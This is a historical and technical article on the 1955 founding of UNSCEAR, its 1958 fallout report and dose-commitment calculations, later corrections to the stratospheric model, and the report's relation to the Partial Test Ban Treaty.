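# UNSCEAR's 1958 fallout report and the Partial Test Ban Treaty

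## Atmospheric nuclear tests and the founding of the UN radiation committee

The UN General Assembly created the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR, or the Committee) in December 1955 to gather and assess information about radiation. The Committee is made up of scientists who represent their governments. In August 1958 the UN published its first full assessment, the 228-page *Report of the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation*, which estimated how much radiation the world was receiving from sources including nuclear weapon tests, and what harm it might do. Five years later the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

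People often connect UNSCEAR's 1958 report with the Partial Test Ban Treaty. *UNSCEAR*, an International Atomic Energy Agency article for the Committee's fiftieth anniversary, credits that report and a second one of 1962 with having "laid the scientific grounds" for the treaty. This is surprising because the Committee had no power to recommend anything about nuclear tests. Whether it deserves the credit depends on what its scientists were able to establish, what their governments let them write, and whether the treaty's negotiators used the reports.

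### Fallout and dose

A nuclear explosion splits the nuclei of uranium or plutonium atoms into lighter ones. The fragments, called fission products, are a mixture of some 300 radioactive forms of about three dozen elements, and each decays at its own rate, giving off radiation. The heat of the explosion vaporises the fission products and carries them upwards in the cloud, where they condense on dust and droplets. Fallout is the part of this material that returns to the ground.

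Where and when fallout lands depends on the size of the particles and the height they reach. Coarse grains drop within hours, up to a few hundred kilometres downwind. Finer debris from smaller explosions stays mostly in the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, where weather happens. Rain brings it down within weeks, and because the prevailing winds blow mainly east or west, most of it lands at latitudes near that of the test site. An explosion in the megaton range (equivalent to a million tons of TNT or more) pushes most of its fine debris into the stratosphere, above the rain. This stratospheric fallout spreads around the world and comes down over months or years. A government could therefore test on a remote atoll and still leave radioactive material in the soil of countries that had no part in its weapons programme.

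The delay also changes which isotopes reach the ground. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so very little of it survives a year in the stratosphere. Strontium-90 and caesium-137, with half-lives of about 29 and 30 years, decay little in that time. Strontium is directly below calcium in the periodic table, and living things take it up in much the same way. It passes from soil to grass to cows to milk, and a growing child builds it into bone. Its radiation there travels only a few millimetres, which is far enough to reach the bone marrow. Caesium behaves more like potassium and spreads through muscle and other soft tissue. Caesium-137 also gives rise to penetrating gamma rays, so it irradiates the whole body, both from food and from the ground, including the reproductive organs, where any inherited damage would begin.

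Most speakers at the UN in 1955 gave their figures in roentgens, a unit for the ionisation that X-rays or gamma rays cause in air. The rem measures dose to the body as the energy absorbed per gram of tissue, weighted by how damaging that kind of radiation is. For X-rays and gamma rays, the two units give nearly the same number. One rem is 1,000 millirem (mrem), or 10 millisieverts in modern units. Fallout also needs a measure that includes future doses, because debris already in the stratosphere will come down even if all testing stops. The dose commitment is the total dose, past and future, that a given amount of testing makes inevitable.

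At the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 777th Meeting* (1955), the Australian delegate, Percy Spender, estimated how much radiation a person at sea level absorbed over thirty years, roughly a generation. His figures were about 1.5 roentgens from cosmic rays, 0 to 3 from soil and rocks, and about 1 from potassium in the body. Together, these natural sources come to between 80 and 180 mrem a year. Medical X-rays added perhaps 0.5 roentgens over the same thirty years in a country with good health services. Spender thought that nuclear tests and reactors together had so far increased the total only slightly.

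How much a slight increase matters depends on the effects of very small doses, about which there were two hypotheses. The threshold hypothesis assumes that doses below some level cause no harm of a given kind. The linear no-threshold hypothesis assumes that harm is proportional to dose down to zero. Suppose, for illustration, that measurements show that a dose of 100 rem gives a person a 1 in 100 chance of some disease. If harm is proportional to dose, a dose of 0.1 rem gives a chance of 1 in 100,000, which is too small for a person to notice or for a doctor to detect in a town. But if 3 billion people each receive 0.1 rem, the expected number of cases is 30,000. If there is instead a threshold anywhere above 0.1 rem, the expected number is zero.

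By the mid-1950s most geneticists accepted that there was no threshold dose below which radiation caused no mutations. For leukaemia and other cancers, there was hardly any evidence at low doses, and whether a threshold existed remained an open question for years. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Biological Hazards of Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1957) tried to reconcile the opposing views. It followed several detailed reports and a long set of congressional hearings, but still found that scientists disagreed about the hazard.

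### The Bikini test and Nehru's standstill

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, a Pacific territory it administered under UN supervision. The yield, about 15 megatons, was double the estimate, according to Physics Today's *The first nuclear test ban treaty* (2009), and the fallout reached the *Fukuryu Maru* (*Lucky Dragon*), a Japanese fishing boat well outside the exclusion zone. Its 23 crew members came home two weeks later with radiation sickness, and the radio operator died that September. Pacific tuna became suspect in Japanese markets. The fallout also reached 239 Marshall Islanders and 28 American servicemen on nearby atolls. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, sent a medical team to care for and study exposed people, with follow-up surveys after 6 and 24 months.

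These were all victims of coarse, local fallout, and the boat alone proved nothing about the thin global kind. But it mattered to the wider argument, partly because of the ash on its deck. As Physics Today recounts, the public had been hearing that hydrogen bombs were "clean". Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the wartime American bomb project, used samples from the boat to work out how the bomb functioned, and calculated that it might produce a thousand times as much fallout as an ordinary atomic bomb. If he was right, a few such tests could produce more fallout than all earlier tests combined, and most of the fine debris would go into the stratosphere.

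On 2 April 1954 the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed in parliament what he called a "standstill agreement", under which the nuclear powers would stop test explosions at once, even if agreement on ending the production and stockpiling of weapons had to wait. He was the first head of government to call for a halt to testing separately from general disarmament. Nehru also asked the nuclear powers and the UN to publicize fully the weapons' known and possible effects. The UN never imposed the standstill. The request for information had more success, though much of the argument at the UN in the autumn of 1955 was about whether it could proceed without a halt to testing.

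### The debate of 1955

In 1955 the United States and India each brought the subject to the General Assembly, and the agenda item kept the wording of both. The American part concerned co-ordinating information about the effects of radiation on health and safety. The Indian part concerned disseminating such information, and specifically mentioned the effects of experimental explosions of thermonuclear bombs. The Assembly's political committee, the First Committee, took up the item at the start of November. Eight countries put forward a joint draft for a scientific committee. *Effects of atomic radiation* (United Nations, 1955) lists them: Australia, Canada, Denmark, Iceland, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States.

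The UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 780th Meeting* (1955) records some of the reasons the United States wanted a committee of scientists. In the memorandum supporting its request, the American government had written that "properly safeguarded nuclear testing" was no threat to human health. If it believed this, it could expect more facts to calm people down, and the Polish delegate complained that the Americans wanted exactly that reassurance. The American delegation also held that the UN's Disarmament Commission should handle a ban on weapons. Talks there were slow and often deadlocked, so sending the question there in practice postponed it. When the matter reached the full Assembly, James Wadsworth, for the United States, added that the world had to understand the dangers of radiation in order to enjoy "the full advantages of the peaceful atom".

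Herran (2013), in *From unscare to UNSCEAR*, goes further and describes diplomatic strategies and intelligence techniques that governments used to control both the scientific debate in the Committee and its public image. The debates of 1955 support the claim about diplomacy. But Sweden had been among the first to suggest an international study, and India, which wanted the tests to stop, had been asking for facts since Nehru's speech. It would therefore be too simple to treat the Committee as an American device for avoiding a test ban.

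The Soviet Union wanted the resolution to take a position on testing. Pierson Dixon, for the United Kingdom, saw no reason to treat radiation from explosions and radiation from peaceful uses differently, since a mutation mattered just as much whichever caused it. The Soviet delegate, Vasily Kuznetsov, replied that test explosions were the chief source of the danger, and that their radiation had as much in common with the controlled radiation of peaceful uses as a hurricane has with a fan. Dixon was surely correct about the biology. But the choice of what to study was also political, because a committee studying all ionising radiation would have to compare fallout with natural background radiation and medical X-rays, both of which were larger sources of exposure.

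V. K. Krishna Menon, who led the Indian delegation, anticipated this argument. He said it was no comfort that people already lived in "a sea of radiation", since what might do harm was an increase over the level to which they had adapted, just as a modest change in temperature can cause disease. The comparison is not strong, because by Spender's figures natural doses already differed by a factor of two from place to place, with no known ill effect. Menon's better argument was that if mutations have no threshold, every addition to the dose causes some, whatever the size of the background.

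Attempts to add language about stopping tests to the resolution failed. Indonesia and Syria proposed an amendment directed at the explosions. India supported it as consistent with its own policy, while Dixon opposed it as a military question that did not belong in the debate. The amendment lost by 36 votes to 16, with 7 abstentions, according to the corrected tally in the UN General Assembly's *Effects of Atomic Radiation* (1955).

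### Who would sit on the Committee

The eight sponsors proposed eleven members: Australia, Brazil, Canada, Czechoslovakia, France, India, Japan, Sweden, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Wadsworth and Dixon defended the small number as efficient. Menon warned against "an oligarchy in the field of atomic energy" and suggested that countries with no stake in nuclear weapons might be the best judges of the evidence. He asked to add Egypt and Mexico, and the Soviet Union asked to add the People's Republic of China and Romania.

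The successful proposal came from the twenty Latin American delegations. According to the UN General Assembly's record of 4 November, José Trujillo of Ecuador pointed out that the draft gave four seats to what he called the Anglo-Saxon countries and one to all of Latin America. His amendment added Argentina, Belgium, Egypt and Mexico. The United States said it deeply regretted having to oppose the amendment, but it passed with the Latin American bloc's support, bringing the Committee to fifteen members. Communist governments held two of the seats. Japan, which did not join the UN until the end of 1956, needed a special invitation.

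China stayed out, and the dispute about China continued over the rules for sharing information. Under the draft, the Committee could receive information only from states that belonged to the UN or to one of its specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization. In 1955 that excluded the government in Beijing. Menon tried to remove the restriction and insisted that he had no political motive, arguing that radiation, like the weather or an epidemic, spread regardless of membership. The Americans answered that the amendment would reopen questions of membership that the Assembly had already settled. At the UN General Assembly's *550th Plenary Meeting* (1955), on 3 December, India forced a vote and lost by 28 to 21, with 8 abstentions. A second amendment, which would have lifted the same restriction on who received the Committee's documents, lost by 30 to 22, with 7 abstentions. The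 Assembly then adopted the whole text without a vote, as resolution 913 (X). Kuznetsov supported the resolution, although he listed its "serious weaknesses".

### What the resolution allowed

Under the resolution, governments were to send the Committee measurements of radiation and radioactivity in the environment, and scientific work on the effects of radiation on "man and his environment". The Committee was to put the measurements together, review the scientific work, report on its progress every year, and produce a summary by 1 July 1958 with suggestions for further research. It could recommend only uniform methods for collecting samples and counting radiation, which it needed to compare measurements from different countries.

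Governments disagreed about how far the Committee should judge the reports it received. India had wanted the members to evaluate them collectively. Dixon objected that agreement was extraordinarily difficult "even among the geneticists of a single country", and that the first task was to bring out the facts. The resolution gave the Committee narrow permission to evaluate each report for its usefulness. A British minister, Robin Turton, soon described this more broadly, telling the House of Commons on 28 November that the Committee would "receive, collate, evaluate and publish" information on radiation (Hansard, 1955).

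The Committee could not set exposure limits and had no mandate to comment on whether tests should continue. The Soviet Union had wanted it to work on protection and the treatment of radiation sickness as well, but the sponsors left those to other organisations. The Committee also had no instruments of its own. Carlos Romulo of the Philippines had suggested that the UN set up monitoring posts where national networks left gaps, and that the nuclear powers invite the Committee to observe their tests. He did not press the first idea, and the second was not taken up. The Committee therefore depended on what governments chose to send, and the governments conducting the tests had the most to send.

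The committee's members were not independent of their governments. When the Assembly's budget committee agreed to pay the scientists' travel and living costs, which it put at $43,000, Wadsworth objected that this would give a false impression. He said the scientists would represent states and owe their appointment to governments, so the UN should not pay them as if they served in a personal capacity. Dixon agreed, though a month earlier he had argued that eminent scientists would join only if assured that the work would be "essentially scientific". The members were both scientists and national delegates, and anything they signed would have to be acceptable to Washington, Moscow and London. This made agreement harder to reach, but it also made it awkward for a government to disown the result.

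### The first session

The Committee met for the first time at UN headquarters in New York from 14 to 23 March 1956. It elected C. E. Eddy of Australia as chairman and Carlos Chagas of Brazil as vice-chairman, and it spent most of the session on the scope and organisation of its work. UNSCEAR's *Premier rapport annuel du Comité scientifique pour l'étude des effets des radiations* (1956) lists the five subjects it settled on:

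- genetics
- the effects of radiation from isotopes absorbed in the body, and of radiation from outside it
- natural background radiation
- exposure in medicine and at work
- contamination of the environment

Fallout comes under the last of the five headings, along with radioactive waste, and none of the headings mentions weapons. This arrangement follows from the choice the Assembly had made in November. Testing continued outside the Committee. On 29 March, less than a week after the session closed, the UN Trusteeship Council approved a new American test series in the Marshall Islands over Soviet and Indian objections.

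On 9 April the Committee's secretary wrote to governments asking for data. By the second session, which opened on 26 October, 24 governments and one specialised agency had sent in fifty reports. Japan submitted an eight-part report, the first part of which covered the effects of the 1954 Bikini explosion on Japanese livestock and silkworms. The Chinese government in Taiwan sent a report, but Beijing did not. The Americans and the British each submitted a general review of the biological hazards. In the same year, the US National Academy of Sciences and the British Medical Research Council published national studies, which the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (1956) treated as its two basic documents on the question.

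Eddy had died between the sessions, and Chagas took over as chair. The Committee could not advise governments about bombs, but it did draft letters to medical journals about the responsibility of doctors in their use of X-rays.

By November 1956, strontium-90 from weapon tests and nuclear waste was first on the list of matters to which UNSCEAR was paying particular attention. The Committee wanted to know how much strontium-90 there was in the stratosphere, in deposited fallout, in air, water, soil and grass, in the main foods that contain calcium, and in human bones, "notably those of children". It also asked how much calcium and natural strontium soils and foods contained, since these affect how much strontium-90 the body absorbs, and wanted measurements of caesium-137 from the stratosphere down to the human body.

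## How the committee calculated the radiation dose from fallout

In 1958, laboratories could measure the strontium-90 in a sample of rain, milk or bone, but scientists had to estimate the total dose that fallout would eventually give the world's population. Most of that dose was still to come, because most of the long-lived debris was thought to be in the stratosphere. To estimate it, they had to work out how fast the debris would come down, how much would collect on the ground, how much would pass into food and bone, and what dose it would give there.

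The calculation appears in two documents. In Annex D of its 1958 report (UN document A/3838), the Committee reviewed the fallout measurements, set out two ways in which testing might continue, and estimated the effects on the most heavily exposed generation. *An Approach to a General Method of Computing Doses and Effects* (1958), a working paper by the UN secretariat and a group of the Committee's experts, took most of its assumptions from Annex D but added up the doses over all future time. It was finished just before the Committee's fifth session (9 to 13 June), and the Committee did not have time to study and accept it. The Committee released the paper anyway, as a work of "substantial scientific interest", and the Secretary-General distributed it with the report on 10 August, according to the United Nations record of that December. The equations, dose commitments and carbon-14 figures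 that follow come from this working paper, which the Committee had not endorsed as it had Annex D.

The experts listed sixteen steps between a nuclear test and the dose that its strontium-90 gives to bone marrow, and nine of the steps involved an assumption.

### From the stratosphere to the ground

The calculation began with measurements. Laboratories collected rain and dust and separated out the strontium-90 by slow chemical analysis. The United States Atomic Energy Commission's *Contamination from Weapon Tests* (1958) covers air, water, milk and human bone, samples from high altitude, and caesium-137 in living people. The Committee depended on governments and UN agencies for such data, and UNSCEAR's *List of reports submitted to the Committee* (1958) fills 22 pages of the report. The Committee also took its estimates of how fast fallout left the stratosphere from a British study, an American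 one, and the representative of the World Meteorological Organization.

Nobody had a good measurement of how much strontium-90 the stratosphere held, and Hansard's *Radioactive Fall Out* (1959), a British government statement, explains why. The US Department of Defense had sampled the debris with balloons, but the results were hard to interpret. In principle, scientists could subtract what had already come down from the total that the explosions had put up, but they did not know these amounts precisely enough. They could also estimate roughly how long the debris had been in the air by comparing the short-lived and long-lived isotopes in fresh fallout. If debris stays up for ten years on average, the stratosphere must hold about ten times what comes down in a year.

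The Committee made a simple assumption in Annex D, which the experts wrote as an equation:

F = kQ

Q is the amount of strontium-90 (or caesium-137) in the stratosphere, in millicuries per square kilometre of the earth's surface. A millicurie is the amount of material in which 37 million atoms decay every second. F is the amount that comes down on each square kilometre in a year. The experts set the constant k at 0.1 a year, so a tenth of the stratosphere's content falls out each year.

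Strontium-90 and caesium-137 also decay, and for both the experts used a rate of 0.025, or 2.5 per cent, a year. If n is the amount that new tests put into the stratosphere each year, and A is the amount that has accumulated on the ground, then

dQ/dt = n − 0.025Q − F

dA/dt = F − 0.025A

Nuclear tests add radioactive material to the stratosphere, and fallout and decay remove it. Fallout adds to the deposit on the ground, which shrinks as the material decays.

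For the end of 1958 the experts used a fallout rate of 1.5 millicuries per square kilometre a year and a ground deposit of 5 millicuries per square kilometre. With k at 0.1, this rate implies that the stratosphere held 15, three times as much as the ground. These figures are averages over the whole surface of the earth, but fallout was heavier at the latitudes where most people lived. Weighting each latitude by its population gave an average about twice as high, so the experts doubled the fallout rate to 3 and the deposit to 10. They kept the factor of 2 for all future years, although they thought that fallout might spread more evenly once tests stopped.

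The Committee chose a deliberately cautious value for k. In the passage of Annex D that Hansard reprints, it reported that about 12 per cent of the stratosphere's strontium-90 seemed to come down each year, which corresponds to an average stay of about 8 years. It considered 5 years the best value and 10 years a reasonable upper limit, and it used 10 because this tended to give pessimistic results. It also admitted that the idea of a constant yearly fraction was "inconsistent with meteorological principle", but said that "nothing better can be offered at present".

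### Two assumptions about future tests

Because nobody could predict how many bombs the nuclear powers would explode, the Committee considered two patterns of future testing in Annex D. The working paper gives the amount of radioactive material that each pattern would put into the stratosphere.

Under assumption (a), fallout keeps coming down at the 1958 rate for as long as tests continue. This requires the stratosphere's content to stay at 15 millicuries per square kilometre, so each year the tests have to replace the 1.5 that falls out and the 0.375 (2.5 per cent) that decays, a total of 1.875.

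Under assumption (b), the tests put as much radioactive material into the atmosphere each year as they did on average from 1954 to 1958. In the model, 15 millicuries per square kilometre were in the stratosphere at the end of that period, 5 were on the ground, and a little over 1 had decayed. Dividing the total by five years gives 4.25 millicuries per square kilometre a year.

Assumption (a) implies cutting testing to less than half the average of the previous five years, although it sounds like a continuation of current practice. The fallout rate in 1958 was low compared with the rate of testing because, according to the model, most of the debris had not yet come down. Assumption (b) is therefore a better guide to what would have happened if the nuclear powers had continued testing as before.

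If the tests had continued for long enough, the stratosphere's content would have levelled off when it lost as much each year as the tests added, 4.25 millicuries per square kilometre. The stratosphere loses 12.5 per cent of its content a year, 10 per cent to fallout and 2.5 per cent to decay, so the level would be 4.25 ÷ 0.125, or 34 millicuries per square kilometre. A tenth of this, 3.4, would come down each year. Doubling that to allow for where people live gives a fallout rate of 6.8 millicuries per square kilometre a year. The deposit on the ground loses only 2.5 per cent a year, so it would build up to 6.8 ÷ 0.025, or 272 millicuries per square kilometre.

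The fallout rate approaches its final value much sooner than the deposit does. By the working paper's formulas, after 20 years of testing the fallout rate would be about 6.5, or 95 per cent of its final value. The deposit would be about 93, a third of its final value of 272, and would take more than a century to come close to that value.

### Caesium-137 and the reproductive organs

To estimate genetic damage, the experts needed the dose to the gonads, the reproductive organs. They assumed that most of the dose from stratospheric fallout came from caesium-137.

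The dose from the ground depends on the accumulated deposit. If one millicurie of caesium-137 per square kilometre is spread over a flat plain, direct radiation gives a person standing there 0.08 mrem a year. Scattered radiation roughly doubles this, and shielding by body tissue reduces the total to 60 per cent, which leaves about 0.1 mrem. But people live in buildings, the ground is uneven, and weather washes caesium into the soil. The experts divided by 10 to allow for this, which gave 0.01 mrem a year for each millicurie per square kilometre. Other scientists had suggested factors from 3 to 21, and the experts warned that the uncertainty might be greater than this range.

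The dose from caesium in food depends on recent fallout, because plants take up little caesium from the soil and the body excretes it fairly quickly. The experts used measurements of people in Britain and the United States, who received about 1 mrem a year from the caesium in their bodies in 1956 and 1957. About 3 millicuries per square kilometre fell on the two countries each year at the time, so each millicurie per square kilometre gave roughly 0.3 mrem.

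Under assumption (b), the yearly gonad dose at equilibrium is therefore

0.3 × 6.8 + 0.01 × 272 = 4.76 mrem

Tests under assumption (b) would eventually add a few per cent to the natural dose of 80 to 180 mrem a year.

Tropospheric fallout contains many short-lived isotopes, and the experts had to add its dose separately. They assumed that it gave the world's population an average of 0.5 mrem for each year of testing. They called this estimate "very uncertain" because they knew too little about where such fallout had landed and had few data on short-lived isotopes in food.

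### Strontium-90 and the bone marrow

The dose from strontium-90 was harder to calculate because strontium-90 stays in bone for years and the amount that reaches bone depends on diet. Since strontium follows calcium into bone, scientists measured the amount of strontium-90 relative to calcium. They used strontium units, each equal to one trillionth of a curie of strontium-90 per gram of calcium.

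The experts used data on milk from Perry, in New York State, and from the United Kingdom, and data on rice from Japan. They assumed that a person got all their calcium from one of these foods. For each millicurie of strontium-90 per square kilometre of ground, newly formed bone would contain 0.15 strontium units on the milk diet and 0.9 on the rice diet. The milk figure is lower partly because cows pass calcium into their milk more readily than strontium. At the equilibrium deposit of 272 millicuries per square kilometre, the bone would contain about 41 units on the milk diet and 245 on the rice diet.

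One strontium unit throughout the skeleton gives the marrow about 0.6 mrem a year. But bone that formed earlier does not match bone that is forming now. Adults replace their bone slowly, and the strontium already in it decays. After allowing for age and for the smaller amount of marrow in children, the experts calculated that the average marrow dose was about half of what it would be if everyone's whole skeleton matched its newest mineral. The results are

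milk diet: 272 × 0.15 × 0.6 × 0.5 = about 12 mrem a year

rice diet: 272 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = about 73 mrem a year

Nobody knew how quickly human bone replaces its calcium at different ages, but this uncertainty had little effect on the factor of a half, and therefore on the dose. The experts tested this by considering two extremes. In one, bone exchanges its calcium so fast that it always matches the diet. In the other, it takes up calcium only during childhood and keeps it for life. For likely lifespans and rates of exchange, the factor stayed between 0.5 and 0.8. Fast exchange removes the strontium that a child has stored, but it also lets the adult take up more, and the two effects nearly cancel.

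Changing the diet from milk to rice multiplied the marrow dose by six, while changing from assumption (a) to assumption (b) only roughly doubled it. Both diets were simplifications, since nobody gets all their calcium from a single food, but comparing them showed that a world average could hide large differences between countries.

### Dose commitment

The yearly doses at equilibrium are those people would receive after tests had continued for a century or more. The same numbers have a more practical use, because they also equal the total dose that a single year of testing causes.

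At equilibrium, the dose people receive in any one year comes from that year's tests and those of earlier years. If every year's tests are alike, this annual dose equals the total dose from one year's tests by the time all their debris has decayed. So under assumption (b), each year of testing commits the world to an average gonad dose of 4.8 mrem from stratospheric fallout, or 5.3 mrem with tropospheric fallout included. It also commits people on a milk diet to a marrow dose of about 12 mrem, and people on a rice diet to about 73 mrem. Under assumption (a), the figures are 2.6 mrem for the gonads, 5.4 mrem for marrow on the milk diet and 32 mrem for marrow on the rice diet.

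A dose commitment was more useful than a yearly dose in a debate about stopping tests, because it assigned each dose to the test that caused it. The model estimated that stratospheric fallout was giving the gonads only about 1 mrem a year at the end of 1958. A government could have quoted this figure correctly, but it covered only the small early part of the dose from past tests. One more year of testing at the recent average would eventually add a dose almost five times as large as that yearly dose.

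The same method gave a total gonad dose, past and future, of about 27 mrem from tests up to the end of 1958, excluding carbon-14. Stratospheric fallout accounted for 24 mrem of this, of which people had received only 3.2 mrem by the end of 1958. About four-fifths of the 27 mrem would therefore arrive later, even if testing stopped. By the working paper's formulas, the deposit on the ground would keep rising for about 13 years after the last test, from 10 millicuries per square kilometre to about 23, until it decayed faster than new fallout arrived.

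So a ban could prevent a calculable amount of future dose, though not the dose from past tests. Ten more years of testing under assumption (b) would add about 53 mrem, twice the commitment from all testing up to 1958. Supporters of a ban could cite that figure, while opponents could reply that natural sources would give people at least 800 mrem over the same ten years.

Adding up doses in this way makes sense only if there is no threshold. To allow for a possible threshold, the experts also calculated the highest doses a person born in the worst year might receive over a period of life. They chose 30 years for the gonads, because that is the average age of having children, and 70 years for the marrow. The table gives the United Nations figures for assumption (b), in mrem.

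| Tests stop at the end of | Gonads, 30 years | Marrow, 70 years, milk diet | Marrow, 70 years, rice diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 18 | 83 | 500 |
| 1968 | 50 | 235 | 1,420 |
| 1978 | 79 | 375 | 2,250 |
| 1988 | 97 | 495 | 3,000 |
| never | 158 | 1,130 | 6,760 |

The largest figure, 6,760 mrem, is comparable with what a person receives from natural radiation in 70 years. The others are much smaller. But the experts could not say whether any of them was safe, because the available data were consistent with a threshold for leukaemia anywhere between 0 and 400 rem.

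These figures are also averages within the body and across the population. Strontium-90 does not spread evenly through bone, and the experts thought the most heavily exposed marrow might receive about ten times the average dose. Infants could also receive more than their parents. Strontium-89, with a half-life of about 51 days, added only 0.1 mrem to the average marrow dose for each year of tests. But a child whose bones began to form as contamination reached its seasonal peak might receive about 10 mrem from it in the first year of life.

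### Why carbon-14 was counted separately

Nuclear explosions release neutrons, which turn some of the nitrogen in the air into carbon-14. The carbon-14 becomes part of carbon dioxide and then enters plants, animals and people. Naturally occurring carbon-14 gives the gonads about 1.5 mrem a year.

Scientists in New Zealand and in northern countries had found that the carbon-14 in the lower atmosphere had increased by between 5 and 10 per cent since 1954. The experts worked out the long-term effect as follows:

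- They assumed that only a quarter of the carbon-14 from the tests had reached the lower atmosphere, the same share as for strontium-90 and caesium-137. The eventual increase would therefore be four times as large.
- The carbon-14 would then mix with the carbon in living things and the oceans, which together with the air hold about 60 times as much carbon as the air alone. This would dilute the increase to between a third and two-thirds of one per cent.
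- An increase of this size in the natural 1.5 mrem is between 0.005 and 0.01 mrem a year.
- Carbon-14 has a half-life of about 5,600 years, so the total dose is the same as if this small addition continued at full strength for 8,000 years. This gives between 40 and 80 mrem.

The carbon-14 from tests up to 1958 would therefore eventually give the world's population a larger gonad dose than all the other fallout combined, though at a yearly rate too small to notice. The experts kept it separate from the 27 mrem because most of it would reach people in the distant future, and they found that hard to compare with a dose received within a human lifetime.

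Leaving carbon-14 out of the sum was a reasonable way to present the figures, but it does not follow from the rest of the method. The experts had said earlier in the paper that if harm is proportional to dose, the total effect does not depend on when people receive the dose. By that rule, carbon-14 belonged in the sum. The omission reflected a judgment about how much people living thousands of years later should count in a decision about tests, as well as doubt about calculations over such long periods. The experts also left out any damage that might occur when a carbon-14 atom inside DNA turns into nitrogen, because nobody had measured such an effect.

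### How long the debris really stayed up

The Committee doubted its assumption about the stratosphere from the beginning, and later measurements showed that debris usually came down much faster than assumed.

This error mattered because the Committee measured the fallout rate and inferred from it how much strontium-90 the stratosphere held. For a given fallout rate, a longer stay in the stratosphere implies a larger reservoir. With k at 0.2, which corresponds to the 5-year stay that the Committee thought most likely, the same rate implies half as much debris still to come. If every other constant stays the same, the commitment from tests up to 1958 then falls from 27 mrem to about 19. The error would have mattered little if the Committee had known how much strontium-90 the explosions put up, because the isotope decays so slowly that about 80 per cent of it reaches the ground even at the rate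 of a tenth a year, and a faster rate would only bring that share closer to 100 per cent.

In April 1959 a British government statement in Hansard reported that strontium-90 had been coming down in British rain at about twice the earlier rate since May 1958. Heavy summer rain explained part of this, but the rate stayed high afterwards. The government thought the likely cause was the Soviet tests of autumn 1958, whose debris might have come down faster because the explosions took place at high latitudes. It also reported that the US Department of Defense now believed the usual estimates of how long debris stayed in the stratosphere were too high. If so, the government said, the UN Committee's figures had been unnecessarily pessimistic.

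The American evidence was clearer three years later, in the 1962 congressional hearings published as *Radiation Standards, Including Fallout*. The record describes the early model as a "thoroughly mixed reservoir", in which debris spreads through the whole stratosphere before it leaks out. The Soviet tests of autumn 1958 were a good check on this model because scientists could recognise their debris by its short-lived isotopes. Observations accounted for about 0.8 million curies of strontium-90 from these tests, and the record reports that 80 per cent of it had come down by the end of 1959. At a tenth a year, only about a tenth would have come down by then. Estimates of the total varied, most likely because fallout was greater over the oceans. If so, the true share was even higher.

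The stratosphere therefore did not behave like a single tank. Its lower boundary is at about 30,000 feet in the far north and about 50,000 feet near the equator, and debris at high latitudes tended to leave sooner than debris near the equator. Later results confirmed that the ten-year figure was much too long. Feely, Seitz and colleagues measured the debris for two years after the last high-yield atmospheric tests of the early 1960s. Their paper *Transport and fallout of stratospheric radioactive debris*, submitted in November 1965, reported that half of the particles left the stratosphere in about 10 months, compared with almost 7 years if k were 0.1. Half of the carbon-14, which is present as a gas, left in about 18 months.

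The early dose estimates had other errors too, some of which made them too low. *Radiation Standards, Including Fallout* compares American predictions from 1959 with what scientists knew in 1962. The 1959 predictions of bone and marrow doses over 70 years were too high by a factor of about two, because they treated all the strontium-90 in food as coming from the accumulated deposit in the soil, when much of it came from fresh fallout on leaves and grass. When fallout is heavy and the deposit is still small, this mistake exaggerates the danger of each millicurie in the soil. The UN experts made a similar simplification. Their general formula had separate terms for fresh fallout and for the deposit, but they dropped the term for fresh fallout when they calculated doses decades ahead, so their marrow figures are probably too high for the same reason.

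The American predictions of the genetic dose, however, were too low by about a factor of two because they gave too little weight to short-lived isotopes, which reach people in larger amounts when debris comes down quickly. The British government had recognised in 1959 that more of these isotopes would reach the ground if debris stayed aloft for less time, but had expected only a relatively small increase in dose. The UN experts included short-lived isotopes in the tropospheric dose, an estimate they had called very uncertain. They made no estimate for the thyroid, where iodine-131 collects. In the American figures of 1962, the thyroid had the largest dose from tests relative to natural radiation, about 9 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for bone marrow.

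These American figures cover all tests up to 1961 and are upper estimates for the United States. They amount to only a few per cent of natural radiation over the same periods, roughly what the UN experts had calculated in 1958 for several more decades of testing. The model was wrong about the stratosphere by a large factor, but the dose errors were smaller, partly because the experts had based several steps of the calculation on measurements of food and people.

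### The total dose from atmospheric tests

Atmospheric tests continued until October 1980, according to Burkart, although much less often after the 1963 treaty. *Statistical modeling of trends in infant mortality after atmospheric nuclear weapons testing* (Körblein, 2023) gives their combined explosive power as 545 megatons and cites an estimate of 30 million person-sieverts for the total dose to the world's population. One person-sievert is equivalent to one person receiving one sievert (100 rem), or 1,000 people each receiving a thousandth of a sievert. The estimate for the 1986 Chernobyl accident is 600,000 person-sieverts, one-fiftieth as much.

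This total cannot be compared directly with the 27 mrem of 1958 because it includes the many large later tests and covers the whole body rather than the gonads alone. It also includes carbon-14, which contributes most of the dose, over thousands of years and to a larger population than that of 1958. The UN experts had kept carbon-14 out of their main total but warned that its dose "may well come to exceed" the rest.

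## What the report said fallout could do to human health

To estimate how much illness a dose would cause, the Committee's experts needed to know how many people would fall ill for each rem received. Nobody had observed this at doses as small as those from fallout, so the experts had to start with data on people who had received much larger doses and make assumptions about the effects of smaller ones.

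Total case numbers for inherited damage and for leukaemia, a cancer of the blood-forming cells in the bone marrow, appear only in an unendorsed United Nations working paper. In Annex D of its own report, the Committee estimated annual cases, but it gave no totals.

### Leukaemia after large doses

By 1958 doctors had found unusually high rates of leukaemia among the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and among British patients treated with X-rays for ankylosing spondylitis, a painful inflammation of the spine. The Atomic Bomb Casualty Commission, an American research body, had studied the survivors since 1947. The X-ray treatment gave the patients' marrow a high dose because the spine contains a large part of an adult's active marrow. W. M. Court Brown and Richard Doll studied these patients, and the UN experts cited their 1958 *Lancet* article on where a threshold for leukaemia might lie.

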